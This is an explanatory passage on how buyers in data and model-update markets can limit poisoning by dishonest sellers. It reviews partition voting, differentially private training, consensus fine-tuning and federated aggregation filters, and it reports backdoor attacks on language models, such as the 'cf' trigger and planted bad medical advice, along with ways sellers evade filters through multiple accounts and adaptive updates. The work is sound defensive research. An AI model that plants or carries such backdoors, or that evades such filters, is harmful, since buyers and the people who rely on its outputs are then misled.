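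Valuing each record separately does not solve this, because the 50 poisoned records would score near zero, as would many honest but redundant ones. Adding records with the trigger to the reference set would expose the poisoned ones, but the hospital does not know the trigger. Markets for model updates have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces* (2025), sellers who planted backdoors kept high similarity scores and collected rewards.

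## Training methods that limit any one seller's influence

Inspection and valuation don't reliably catch sellers who sabotage their data, so a buyer can also choose a training method that limits how much any one seller can change the model. Such a method requires the buyer to know who supplied each record, but not which sellers are dishonest.

### Why it helps to know who sold what

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of patients has a certain disease, and the true share is 30%. It buys 10,000 records from each of 100 clinics, ten of which are dishonest and mark every patient as sick. If the hospital pools the records without tracking who sold them, it will estimate that 37% of patients are sick. It can't tell the pooled records apart from honest data in which the share really is 37%.

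If the hospital knows who sold each record, it can calculate each clinic's share. Chance moves an honest clinic's share by about half a percentage point, so nearly all honest clinics report between 29% and 31%, and the ten that report 100% stand out. To avoid detection, the ten would have to report about 31%, which would raise the overall average by only 0.1 percentage points.

If each seller supplies *k* records, the averages of honest sellers' records differ by chance on the order of 1/√*k*, and a dishonest seller can shift its own average by about that much without standing out. If a fraction *b* of the sellers is dishonest, they can shift the overall result by about *b*/√*k*. With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 10,000, that is 0.001. If the records don't identify their sellers, the dishonest sellers can shift the result by about *b*, or 0.1, a hundred times as much.

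Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved that this is close to the best a buyer can do when estimating how often each value on a fixed list occurs. If error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true frequencies, no method can guarantee an error below *b*/√(2*k*), even with infinitely many sellers. Their method reaches that order of error, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the list, and their proof covers it only when fewer than one seller in 900 is dishonest.

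Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a much faster method. It works on groups of values, such as all lung diseases:

1. Calculate each seller's share of records in the group, and take the median of these shares.
2. Give a score of zero to every seller close to the median, and give the others the square of their distance from it.
3. If the scores add up to too much, remove sellers at random, with the highest scorers the most likely to go, until the total is acceptable.
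4. Repeat with other groups of values until none has a high total.

Each removal has at least a 95% chance of hitting a dishonest seller. The proof covers cases where up to 40% of sellers are dishonest, but it guarantees only an error of at most 100*b*√(ln(1/*b*)/*k*). In the example that comes to about 0.15, which is no better than pooling the records. The method did far better in simulations, where even with 49% of sellers dishonest it came close to the accuracy of a method that was given the identities of the dishonest sellers. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extended the approach to continuous measurements and to some simple kinds of classification.

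### Trusting sellers who resemble most of the others

A buyer usually wants a model that makes predictions. In 1993 Kearns and Li proved that if an attacker can alter each training record with probability *b*, no method can guarantee such a model an error rate below *b*/(1 − *b*), however many records there are. At *b* = 0.1 the limit is 11%.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that this limit disappears if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sellers and the buyer keeps each seller's records separate. The buyer's model then approaches the best one possible as each seller supplies more records.

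One method compares every pair of sellers by searching for the model whose error rate differs most between the two sellers' records. If even that difference is small, training on one seller's records is about as good as training on the other's. The buyer trusts any seller whose records are this similar to those of at least half of the other sellers, and trains on the records of all trusted sellers. A dishonest seller may still be trusted, but because most sellers are honest, its records must resemble those of at least one honest seller, so they can't do much harm.

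Buyers commonly merge everyone's records before training, but Konstantinov and colleagues proved that merging loses this protection. If a tenth of the sellers are dishonest, they can in some cases push the error rate above 1.4% however much data the buyer collects, even though a perfect model exists. They also proved that adding more sellers need not help if the same fraction is dishonest, but that collecting more records from each seller does. For the same money, a buyer gets a better guarantee from 10,000 records from each of 100 sellers than from 100 records from each of 10,000.

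The method is hard to use in practice because nobody can search through every neural network a buyer might train, and the analysis ignores how much computation is needed. It also guarantees only average accuracy on ordinary data, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### One vote per seller

A guarantee for each individual answer would cover backdoors too. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provide one by splitting the training data between many models and having them vote. They split it record by record. A buyer who wants protection from dishonest sellers can adapt the method as follows:

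1. Assign each seller to one of 25 groups by a rule that depends only on that seller's identity, so that nobody else's arrival or departure can move it.
2. Train a separate model on each group's records, with fixed random settings so that the same records always produce the same model.
3. When a new patient arrives, run all 25 models and return the answer that gets the most votes.

Each seller's data reaches only one model, so a dishonest seller controls at most one vote. Suppose that 17 models answer "cancer" and eight answer "no cancer". Four corrupted sellers in four different groups can change four votes, which leaves "cancer" ahead 13 to 12. A fifth seller in another group can change the answer by making it 12 to 13. An answer's certificate is the largest number of corrupted sellers that can never change it, which is four here. The buyer can calculate the certificate for every answer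 from the votes alone.

The proof assumes that a single bad record gives the attacker complete control of a model, so a seller that corrupts all of its records is no more dangerous than one that corrupts a single record. The original version would spread clinic 9's 1,000 records over all 25 models, and a certificate that covers four records would not protect against it.

A certificate means that the model gives the same answer it would have given with honest data, but that answer may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that a certificate protects against backdoors only if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

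Accuracy falls because each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the original version on three image collections. The table's last column gives the number of added or removed records at which the vote is still correct and certified for half of the test images.

| Collection | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Records tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
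| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The method works well on handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, 50 models are about 17 points less accurate than the undefended models of Khaddaj and colleagues, which scored about 87% with a different network. Using more than 50 models reduces both accuracy and protection, because models trained on only 200 or 50 images each are too weak to agree.

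Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels. This would suit a buyer who hires contractors to label records it already holds, since it could use each contractor's labels to train only one model.

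Later work has tried to get more protection from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models, in a pattern that strengthens the certificates. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting may be within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its models learn the task from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, buyers should look for models that learn from less data, for example by starting from a pretrained one.

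### Limiting the effect of each record

A buyer can also train a single model while limiting how far each record can move it. In ordinary training, a record on which the model is badly wrong has a large gradient, so it changes the parameters a lot. The buyer can clip each record's gradient, shortening it if it exceeds a fixed length, then add random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the model.

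Developers mostly use this procedure to protect the privacy of the people in the data. It provides differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718 and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Many versions allow a small probability that this guarantee fails.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that differential privacy also limits poisoning, but that the limit weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records. If one record can change a probability by up to a factor of *e*^ε, then *m* records can change it by up to *e*^(*m*ε). Suppose that training on clean data produces a certain harmful behaviour once in a million runs. With ε = 1, five poisoned records can raise this to at most 148 in a million, but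 with 14 the guarantee no longer sets any limit. With ε = 0.01, far stricter than developers normally use, the guarantee still allows 1,000 poisoned records to raise it to as much as 2.2%.

In practice, the protection can be much better than the proof guarantees. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They put the trigger "cf" into some of the 67,349 training records and gave those records the label the attacker wanted. The table shows the attack success rate.

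| Poisoned records | No defence | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned records and ε = 1, the backdoor almost disappeared, even though the proof provides no guarantee at that setting. Waheed and colleagues explain that clipping and noise suppress the effect of 67 unusual records because they are outliers, but limiting each record's influence is not enough when 3,367 records all push the model in the same direction. Private training lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1. The attack was a standard one that was not designed to evade the defence. Waheed and colleagues also cite experiments on smaller models in which private training made poisoning more effective, so a buyer should test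 the defence on its own model before relying on it.

Limiting the influence of each record fails to protect against a seller who supplies thousands of them. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) describes two ways to protect all of a person's records together, and a buyer could apply either to sellers. The buyer could cap the number of records from each seller and make the limit on each record strict enough to cover them all. Or the buyer could average the gradients of each seller's records and clip the average, so that a seller of 100,000 records can influence the model no more than a seller of 100.

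The second approach suits a buyer with thousands of contractors. With only ten clinics, noise large enough to hide the effect of one would probably hide the effect of the other nine too. The approach also makes large honest sellers contribute less to the model than their volume would justify.

Small language models can be trained from scratch with differential privacy, but this can make them less accurate. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a one-billion-parameter model trained entirely this way, the largest such model with downloadable weights at the time. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares it with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On science topics, the average factual accuracy score was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2, a 2019 model. Differential privacy may not explain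 the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma was trained on the data mixture used for the older Gemma 2.

Clipping also works together with voting. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates that cover both poisoned training data and small changes to the input, so they don't depend on the trigger being harmless on its own. Its experiments still use handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

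### Voting on text

Voting on an essay is harder than voting on a label such as "cancer" or "no cancer". A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an attacker who changes an early token may change everything that follows. The models can vote on every token, but then every model must finish a token before any can start the next. If they vote on whole phrases instead, the votes split among slightly different wordings.

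*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) develops certificates for both approaches. It distinguishes a guarantee that an answer cannot change at all from a guarantee that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer.

In their largest experiment, the models had to choose the right software tool for a request. The researchers divided 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The researchers did not compare this with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to change the vote's choice of tool.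 If each group came from a different seller, that would take at least 249 dishonest sellers out of 500.

Using LoRA reduced the compute enough to train and deploy all 500 models in less than two hours on one graphics processor. Answering a query with all 500 took 150 seconds on a single processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. With enough processors, the models can run in parallel and answer as fast as one, but the buyer still pays for 500 times the computation.

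The 500 models started from the same pretrained model, which probably helps explain why they agreed so often. A backdoor in that pretrained model would affect all 500 votes, and the certificates would not cover it because they apply only to the fine-tuning data.

Guarantees for longer text are weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models on preference data. For one of these models, a single corrupted record could not change the first six tokens of an answer, on average. With nine corrupted records, the guarantee covered only half a token on average. The guarantee against a particular harmful answer was stronger, covering about 21 tokens with one corrupted record and nine tokens with nine records.

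They also tested a real attack that poisoned 10% of the data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case, it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote. The poison was presumably in all 20 groups, so no certificate applied, but the defence still helped a good deal.

### Keeping only what the sellers' models agree on

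In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate model on each seller's data and use these models together to write new answers to the prompts in the training data. They then train a final model on the new answers, so the buyer needs to run only that one.

The models trained on each seller's data write an answer together, one token at a time. The simplest version of the method takes the lowest probability that any model gives each possible next token, then rescales these values to add up to 100%. Suppose two sellers' models are completing the advice "To get healthier, you should …". The first gives "walk" 60%, "rest" 40% and "fast" 0%. The second, whose seller wants to promote fasting, gives them 30%, 10% and 60%. The lowest values are 30%, 10% and 0%, which become 75%, 25% and 0% after rescaling, so "fast" can't be chosen. Another version starts from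 the original model and changes a token's probability only if all the sellers' models moved it in the same direction.

The researchers tested this on models with seven to eight billion parameters and data from two to four sources. In one test, both sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also carried a hidden preference for an animal, passed on through number sequences as in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. The final model produced the joke marker in 86% of its answers and showed almost none of the animal preferences. This is notable because Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find such traits by inspecting the data.

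In another test, four models learned to classify requests to a voice assistant, and one to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The final model classified 86 to 88% of requests correctly, up from 66% before fine-tuning, and gave bad medical answers 2.5 to 5% of the time. These results held even when three of the four sources contained the bad advice, because one clean source was enough to block it.

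A single useless source can block a skill in the same way, for example when a seller sends junk for easy money. When one of four sources lacked the joke, the strict rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. The buyer can relax the rule by accepting whatever three of the four models support, which brought the joke back in 104 of 128 answers. But three dishonest sellers can then outvote the fourth. In the medical test, the relaxed rule let through 1 bad answer out of 80 with one bad source, 13 with two and 36 with three.

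Narang and colleagues offer no certificates and have not tested the rule against sellers who know it and adapt to it. In the medical test, the clean sources all used the same records, as did the bad ones, so the data within each group were more alike than data from independent sellers would be.

### When honest sellers differ and dishonest ones multiply

All of these methods except clipping individual records rely on honest sellers resembling each other. Qiao and Valiant allow each honest seller's population to differ from the target by up to η, which raises the minimum error of any method by at least η. In the example of 100 clinics, the minimum error was about 0.0007 when the clinics had identical populations. If their populations differ by only 0.02, it is nearly 30 times as high, and buying more records from each clinic hardly lowers it.

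These methods would hurt Clinic 3, the honest clinic in the mining town, the most. The method of Konstantinov and colleagues would probably leave out its records because they don't resemble those of most other clinics. Voting would keep the records, but they might not affect the result. If a miner with damaged lungs came to the hospital, 24 models would outvote the one trained on such patients. A method that prevents any single seller from changing an answer also prevents a single honest seller from teaching the model something new. The hospital can avoid this by buying from two or three mining-town clinics and placing their records in enough groups to win a vote, or by training a separate model for such patients.

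The methods that keep sellers separate also treat each account as a separate seller. In the vote of 17 to 8, one operator with five accounts in five different groups can change the answer. An operator with more than half of all the accounts can make the honest sellers look like the outliers. A buyer can put accounts that share an address or a bank into the same group, so that together they control only one vote. Beyond that, the defense depends on the buyer checking sellers' identities before purchase.

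## Markets that sell model updates instead of data

A hospital that buys model updates never receives the sellers' records, so it can't search them for copies or run a detector on them. It gets one number for each parameter of its model, often millions, and must use them to decide whom to pay. Researchers have mostly approached this with robust aggregation, which combines many sellers' updates using rules that limit the effect of a dishonest minority.

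### Why institutions would sell updates

Privacy law gives hospitals a strong reason to sell model updates instead of patient records. Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* that American and European rules make it legally risky to hand over the records, whereas an update computed for one task discloses much less. An attacker can still sometimes reconstruct parts of the records from an update, so sellers may want to add protection such as random noise. The hospital also keeps its records and can sell another update from them later. Drug companies have a commercial motive, since they would like to learn from rivals' chemical data without giving away their own.

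Some of these institutions already train models together. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data, and a coordinator combines the resulting updates. Ten competing drug companies did this with their libraries of chemical compounds in the MELLODDY project, and four UK hospital groups used it to develop a COVID-19 screening test. The members of these projects vet one another beforehand and share the costs under an agreement, without selling anything. Song and colleagues expect this arrangement to stop working once participants differ widely in the amount and quality of their data.

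No market for model updates operates at scale yet, so all the results below come from simulations. Turning a consortium into a market is a small technical step because a coordinator can already filter the updates it receives. In a market, that filter would also determine who gets paid.

### How a round works

Federated learning proceeds in rounds, as Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe in *FLTrust*. In each round, the buyer combines the sellers' updates into one, applies it to the model and sends out the result for the next round.

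A seller of updates can cheat in more ways than a seller of records. A free-rider can send random numbers or reuse the buyer's earlier models instead of training an update. A saboteur can train a backdoor into its copy of the model and then scale up the update so that it outweighs the other sellers' updates.

### Comparing sellers with each other

Plain averaging doesn't protect against an enlarged update. If five sellers propose changing one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100, the average is 20.9, almost entirely because of the last seller.

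A trimmed mean removes the *k* largest and *k* smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With *k* = 1, it drops 0.9 and 100, and the result is 1.13. The buyer has to set *k* at least as high as the number of malicious sellers, so the method doesn't work when half or more of the sellers are malicious.

Krum uses one seller's entire update and discards the others. With *n* sellers, of whom the buyer expects at most *f* to be malicious, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, with *f* = 1, each value is scored against its two nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and 100 scores about 19,500. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

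Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list the conditions that 17 such filters need in order to work. All but one need malicious sellers to be a minority, and ten also assume that every seller's data is a random sample of the same population. A market can't count on either condition, because an attacker may be able to open many accounts easily, and buyers often want a seller's data because it is different. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, likewise conclude from a review of more than 200 papers that differences between participants' data weaken robust aggregation.

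A saboteur can also keep its update within the normal spread of honest ones. Cao and colleagues tested an attack tailored to Krum on a model that recognises handwritten digits, and it raised the error rate from 10% to 90%.

### Comparing sellers with the buyer's own data

Cao and colleagues designed FLTrust to work even when most sellers are malicious. The buyer trains its own copy of the model on a small trusted reference set each round, which gives it a reference update *r*. It then weights each seller's update *g* by how closely the two point in the same direction:

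weight = max(0, (*g* · *r*) / (|*g*| |*r*|))

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The buyer also rescales every update to the length of *r*, so enlarging an update doesn't increase its influence. The buyer then takes the weighted average of the rescaled updates.

Suppose the hospital's model has only two parameters and its reference update is (1, 0). The first number is the kind of change that helps with the hospital's own patients. The second is a change on which the reference set has no bearing. Three sellers respond:

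- Clinic 3, the honest clinic in the mining town, sends (0.6, 0.8). Most of what it has to teach concerns miners. Its weight is 0.6.
- Clinic 9 has trained on good records plus a few that carry the scanner-code trigger, and sends (0.98, 0.2). Its weight is 0.98.
- A clumsier saboteur sends (−6, −8), which points away from the reference. Its similarity is −0.6, so its weight is 0.

The combined update is (0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.98 × (0.98, 0.2)) / 1.58, or about (0.84, 0.43). A plain average would have been (−1.47, −2.33), so FLTrust has protected the model from the clumsy attack. But it gives clinic 9 more influence than clinic 3. If the hospital pays in proportion to weight, clinic 9 gets 62% of the money and clinic 3 gets 38%. The knowledge about miners and the backdoor are both in the second number of the updates, and FLTrust cannot tell them apart.

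In the original tests, FLTrust needed fewer than 100 reference examples. A digit-recognition model trained with it had an error rate of 4% when 60% of participants were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust, the same rate as under plain averaging with no attack. Cao and colleagues also prove that the damage is bounded no matter how many participants are malicious. Their proof covers models simpler than neural networks and assumes that every participant's data comes from the same population as the reference set, so it doesn't apply to clinic 3.

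A buyer that has already trained on its own clean data can easily reuse some of it as a reference set. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), for example, the provider sets aside 1,000 images from an earlier training stage. If every participant gets a weight of zero, the provider applies its own reference update.

### A filter built for markets

*martFL* (Li and Li, 2023) describes a filter designed to get around the verification paradox, in which a buyer wants to check an update before paying for it but has little reason to pay once it has seen it. The buyer encrypts its reference update and sends it to the sellers. Each seller combines the encrypted reference with its own update, without decrypting it, and returns the result. The buyer can read the similarity score from this result but not the seller's update. Sellers have to commit to their updates beforehand so that they can't swap in different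 ones after the buyer has chosen them.

The buyer then sorts the scores into clusters. If all the scores are close together, it accepts every seller. Otherwise it drops the sellers in the low cluster, gives full weight to those in the highest and may give partial weight to those in between. It buys the chosen updates and tests them on its reference set. The seller whose update does best supplies the next round's reference, so the reference is not limited to the buyer's own data.

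Li and Li tested the idea with a reference set drawn mostly from half of the categories. On a collection of news articles, martFL reached 79.7% accuracy and FLTrust reached 44.1%. On small photographs, martFL reached 64.2% and FLTrust reached 10%, which is no better than guessing. When 40% of sellers planted backdoors and many honest ones shared the buyer's bias, martFL's moving reference pointed in a useful direction in at least 95% of rounds on two image collections, but in only 65% and 58% of rounds on two text collections.

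Sellers get some protection too. The buyer publishes the weights and deposits the money before it receives the updates. Afterwards it must prove that it combined the updates using those weights, and it loses a deposit if the proof fails. The buyer uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. The proof does not cover how the buyer arrived at the weights.

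### Who gets paid

Most research on federated learning measures whether the model still works after an attack. Song and colleagues also measured who receives the money. They published their study in 2025, and the figures here are from its 2026 revision.

The researchers simulated a market with ten sellers, three of them malicious. Each malicious seller poisoned half of its records to plant a backdoor and kept the rest clean, since it had to look useful to earn regular income. In each round, a filter accepted or rejected each seller's update, and sellers were paid for accepted updates. The buyer's reference set was clean, matched the test data and was a tenth of the size of the training data. The researchers compared plain averaging with 11 filters on five public datasets. They divided the records in four datasets unevenly, so that each seller had its own mix of categories, and grouped the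 records in the fifth by the person who wrote them.

The table gives results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, for the filters that reject individual sellers. It omits Bulyan, which left the model only 10.7% accurate.

| Filter | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.3% | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
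| Multi-Krum | 19.1% | 90.7% | 17.7% | 58.6% |
| FLTrust | 48.4% | 79.8% | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSight | 46.9% | 78.9% | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| martFL | 46.9% | 74.9% | 62.5% | 42.3% |

FLTrust accepted nearly every seller because it counts any update with a positive similarity. In an average round it paid about seven honest sellers and three malicious ones, so it hardly differed from having no filter. MartFL paid four or five honest sellers and one or two malicious ones. Multi-Krum paid more malicious sellers than honest ones. The backdoor worked at least three quarters of the time under all of them. Six other filters, including the trimmed mean, limit or reweight parts of the updates without rejecting any seller, so all three malicious sellers would be paid in every round.

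Song and colleagues then looked for settings that kept the malicious selection rate at 20% or below and accuracy at 40% or above. On CIFAR-100 with ten sellers, they found none. Paying sellers in proportion to FLTrust's weights didn't help. When the buyer accepted every positive weight, the model was 48.5% accurate and every malicious seller was paid, though together they received only 24.6% of the money. When the buyer required a weight of at least 0.1, almost every seller was excluded and the model learned nothing.

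This result does not hold everywhere, as the other four datasets show.

| Dataset | Accuracy with plain averaging | Multi-Krum: accuracy | Multi-Krum: honest / malicious accepted | martFL: accuracy | martFL: honest / malicious accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters | 89.0% | 88.0% | 42.9% / 0% | 88.9% | 68.8% / 39.1% |
| Texas-100, hospital discharges | 61.4% | 49.5% | 42.9% / 0% | 60.6% | 52.5% / 57.2% |
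| Purchase-100, shopping records | 49.4% | 20.6% | 22.4% / 47.7% | 21.2% | 92.1% / 5.2% |
| TREC-6, questions | 70.8% | 51.3% | 23.8% / 44.4% | 70.0% | 81.0% / 55.0% |

Multi-Krum met the target on the handwritten characters and the hospital discharges, where it accepted no malicious sellers. Judging by the percentages, it accepted three of the ten sellers per round on every dataset, so even when it accepted only honest sellers, it left four of the seven unpaid. MartFL excluded nearly all the malicious sellers on the shopping records, but the model lost more than half of its accuracy. No filter in the study kept malicious selection below 44% on the questions.

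MartFL also met the target on CIFAR-100 when Song and colleagues raised the number of sellers from ten to 100 and kept 30% of them malicious. Its malicious selection rate fell from 43% to 12%, its honest selection rate rose from 64% to 80%, and accuracy was 44.5%. The malicious share of the buyer's payments fell from 22% to 6% because the buyer was paying ten times as many sellers, although Song and colleagues stress that the number of malicious sellers who got paid rose from about 1.3 per round to 3.6. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 33%, which is still too high for a cancer model. Multi-Krum got much worse. It still accepted only about three sellers out of 100, and its accuracy dropped to 3.2%.

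### One operator with several accounts

False identities are especially effective against filters that look for agreement. If clinic 10 sends the same update as clinic 9 in the FLTrust example, clinic 3's share of the money falls from 38% to 23%.

Song and colleagues tested a coordinated group of accounts against martFL. martFL accepted 80% of the group's updates when the group had to estimate what honest updates looked like, and 98% when the group knew exactly. The group's updates formed a tight cluster near the centre, which pushed honest sellers with unusual data to the edge, where the filter treated them as outliers.

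A single dishonest seller can also learn to get past the filter just by noticing when it gets paid. Against martFL, an adaptive seller needed 11 to 20 rounds to settle at an acceptance rate of about 60%, while FLTrust accepted it from the first round. Song and colleagues calculate that the seller breaks even against martFL after about 31 rounds, but their formula double-counts the loss from payments it missed early on. The learning period is also a rough estimate because the test covers only two runs.

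Li and Li had reported that martFL and FLTrust withstand false identities, with accuracy holding up even when 80% of the sellers were fakes run by one attacker. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Li judged success by accuracy. Their purchase records allow a rough check on payments. With 80% fakes on a collection of questions, martFL bought 61% of all updates. Honest sellers can account for at most 20 of those 61 percentage points, so martFL must have bought at least about half of the fakes' updates. The same calculation for FLTrust gives at least about 70%.

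When free-riders made up 30% of the sellers, martFL's accuracy was good, but it bought 87% of all updates, so it must have paid for more than half of the free-riders' worthless ones.

Unlike most filters, FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that are too similar, because it assumes that false identities resemble each other more than honest sellers do. In the Song benchmark it reduced the attack success rate on the shopping records from 89.4% to 48.1%, but made no difference on CIFAR-100 or the handwritten characters. The three malicious sellers in that experiment were not copying each other. FoolsGold would also penalise honest clinics that happen to serve similar patients, as the similarity penalties on Shapley payments do.

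### Dishonest buyers

FLTrust relies on the buyer to supply an honest reference update. Song and colleagues describe several reasons a buyer might not. It may secretly own one of the sellers, so money it pays that seller comes back to it. It may want to use fewer sellers and pay out less. Or it may want to drive some sellers off the platform and bargain harder with those that remain.

In one simulation, a buyer distorted the reference to favour one seller. FLTrust then accepted the favoured seller in every round and most honest sellers in only 40 to 70% of rounds, although it had accepted nearly all of them before. In a second test, the buyer kept changing which categories the reference covered. Sellers' acceptance rates, previously close to 100%, then ranged from 27% to 100%, so an honest clinic could lose most of its income without any change in its work.

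Neither attack had much effect on martFL in these tests, because its decisions depended more on how sellers compared with each other. MartFL's payment proof would not have exposed this buyer, since a buyer can choose unfair weights and then apply them exactly as promised. Secure hardware can prove that the filter ran unaltered, but that would not expose the buyer either, because the filter would still use the distorted reference.

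A buyer can therefore abuse a filter that relies on the buyer's reference, and anyone with several accounts can abuse one that relies on agreement between sellers. Song and colleagues tested only one filter of each type against these attacks, so other designs may do better.

### Privacy noise that looks like poison

A clinic may add random noise to its update before sending it, so that nobody can reconstruct its patients' records. Enough noise gives the clinic a differential privacy guarantee, and a stronger guarantee (a smaller ε) requires more noise.

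In a model with millions of parameters, random noise is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. It makes an update longer without bringing it closer to the reference, so the cosine similarity falls. If clinic 3 adds noise of length 3 to its update of (0.6, 0.8), its similarity drops from 0.6 to about 0.19.

Song and colleagues had honest sellers add noise at three levels while malicious sellers added none. Between no noise and noise at ε = 1, FLTrust's honest selection rate fell from 99.7% to 51.0% and martFL's from 64.2% to 37.1%. FLTrust's final rate is about what one would expect if noise had swamped the updates and made each similarity equally likely to be positive or negative. MartFL also accepted about 67% of malicious sellers, up from 42%, because their updates were now easier to hide among the scattered honest ones.

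The noise also ruined the model, and training stopped early in those runs. This was a harsh test, because ten sellers are too few for the noise to average out. A market with hundreds of sellers might need less noise from each. But the direction of the effect follows from the geometry, and it hurts the sellers who protect patients' privacy most carefully. Song and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, judging an update by whether its variation matches the amount of noise the seller says it added.

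### Honest sellers who leave

A clinic that keeps getting rejected will eventually stop taking part. Song and colleagues tested how this affects a market by running the same ten sellers through five tasks in a row and having honest sellers quit after a set number of consecutive unpaid rounds.

| Unpaid rounds before an honest seller quits | Malicious share of the remaining sellers under martFL |
|---|---|
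| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 39% |

FLTrust lost almost no honest sellers, but only because it paid nearly everybody, including the three cheats.

Patience has a steep effect partly because long runs of rejections are much rarer than short ones. On CIFAR-100, martFL rejected honest sellers 37.5% of the time. If it did so at random, a seller would on average go unpaid twice in a row after about ten rounds, three times after 29 and five times after 214. In practice, rejections fall mostly on sellers with unusual data, so clinic 3 would probably leave first.

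The simulation assumes that malicious sellers never quit. That is reasonable for a saboteur, but a seller that cheats for money would also quit if it earned nothing, so the 100% figure is a worst case. The loss of honest sellers is adverse selection again, except that they leave because of the buyer's own filter rather than a low price. Song and colleagues conclude that filters alone cannot secure such a market and suggest that sellers post collateral.

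### Whether the results would hold in a real market

The benchmark used only small models, with a four-layer image network for the largest task and similarly small networks for text and tables. None of these studies tested a market for large language model updates. The researchers created the sellers by splitting public datasets and chose how much the sellers' data differed. Only the handwritten characters, which they divided by writer, had natural differences between sellers, and Multi-Krum did well on that task.

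The benchmark favors the filters in one respect, because few buyers will have a reference set as large and well matched as the one Song and colleagues provided. When they made the set unrepresentative, selection rates hardly changed, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing in seven of ten runs, compared with none of five when the set matched the task. This happened with both martFL and FLTrust, which contradicts Li and Li's finding that their moving reference coped with a biased starting set. The two teams biased their reference sets differently, and nobody appears to have tested both kinds of bias in one experiment.

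They also disagree about backdoors. On the same collection of questions, Li and Li found that backdoors in martFL's model worked about 8% of the time with 40% of the sellers malicious, while Song and colleagues found 56% with 30% malicious. The two studies used different attacks and different numbers of sellers. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, that differences of this size are common in the field. They found that studies vary widely in how often attackers take part, how much they poison and how uneven the data is. They also found programming errors in published attacks, and one attack became much weaker after they corrected it. Zhang and colleagues' results also varied with the data. On handwritten digits, subtle attacks did the most damage, while on photographs, sending random noise was among the most damaging attacks.

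Dao and colleagues also object to filters like FLTrust on principle, because federated learning is supposed to work without the coordinator holding any data. The objection matters less in a market, where a hospital buying updates usually has some data from its own patients.

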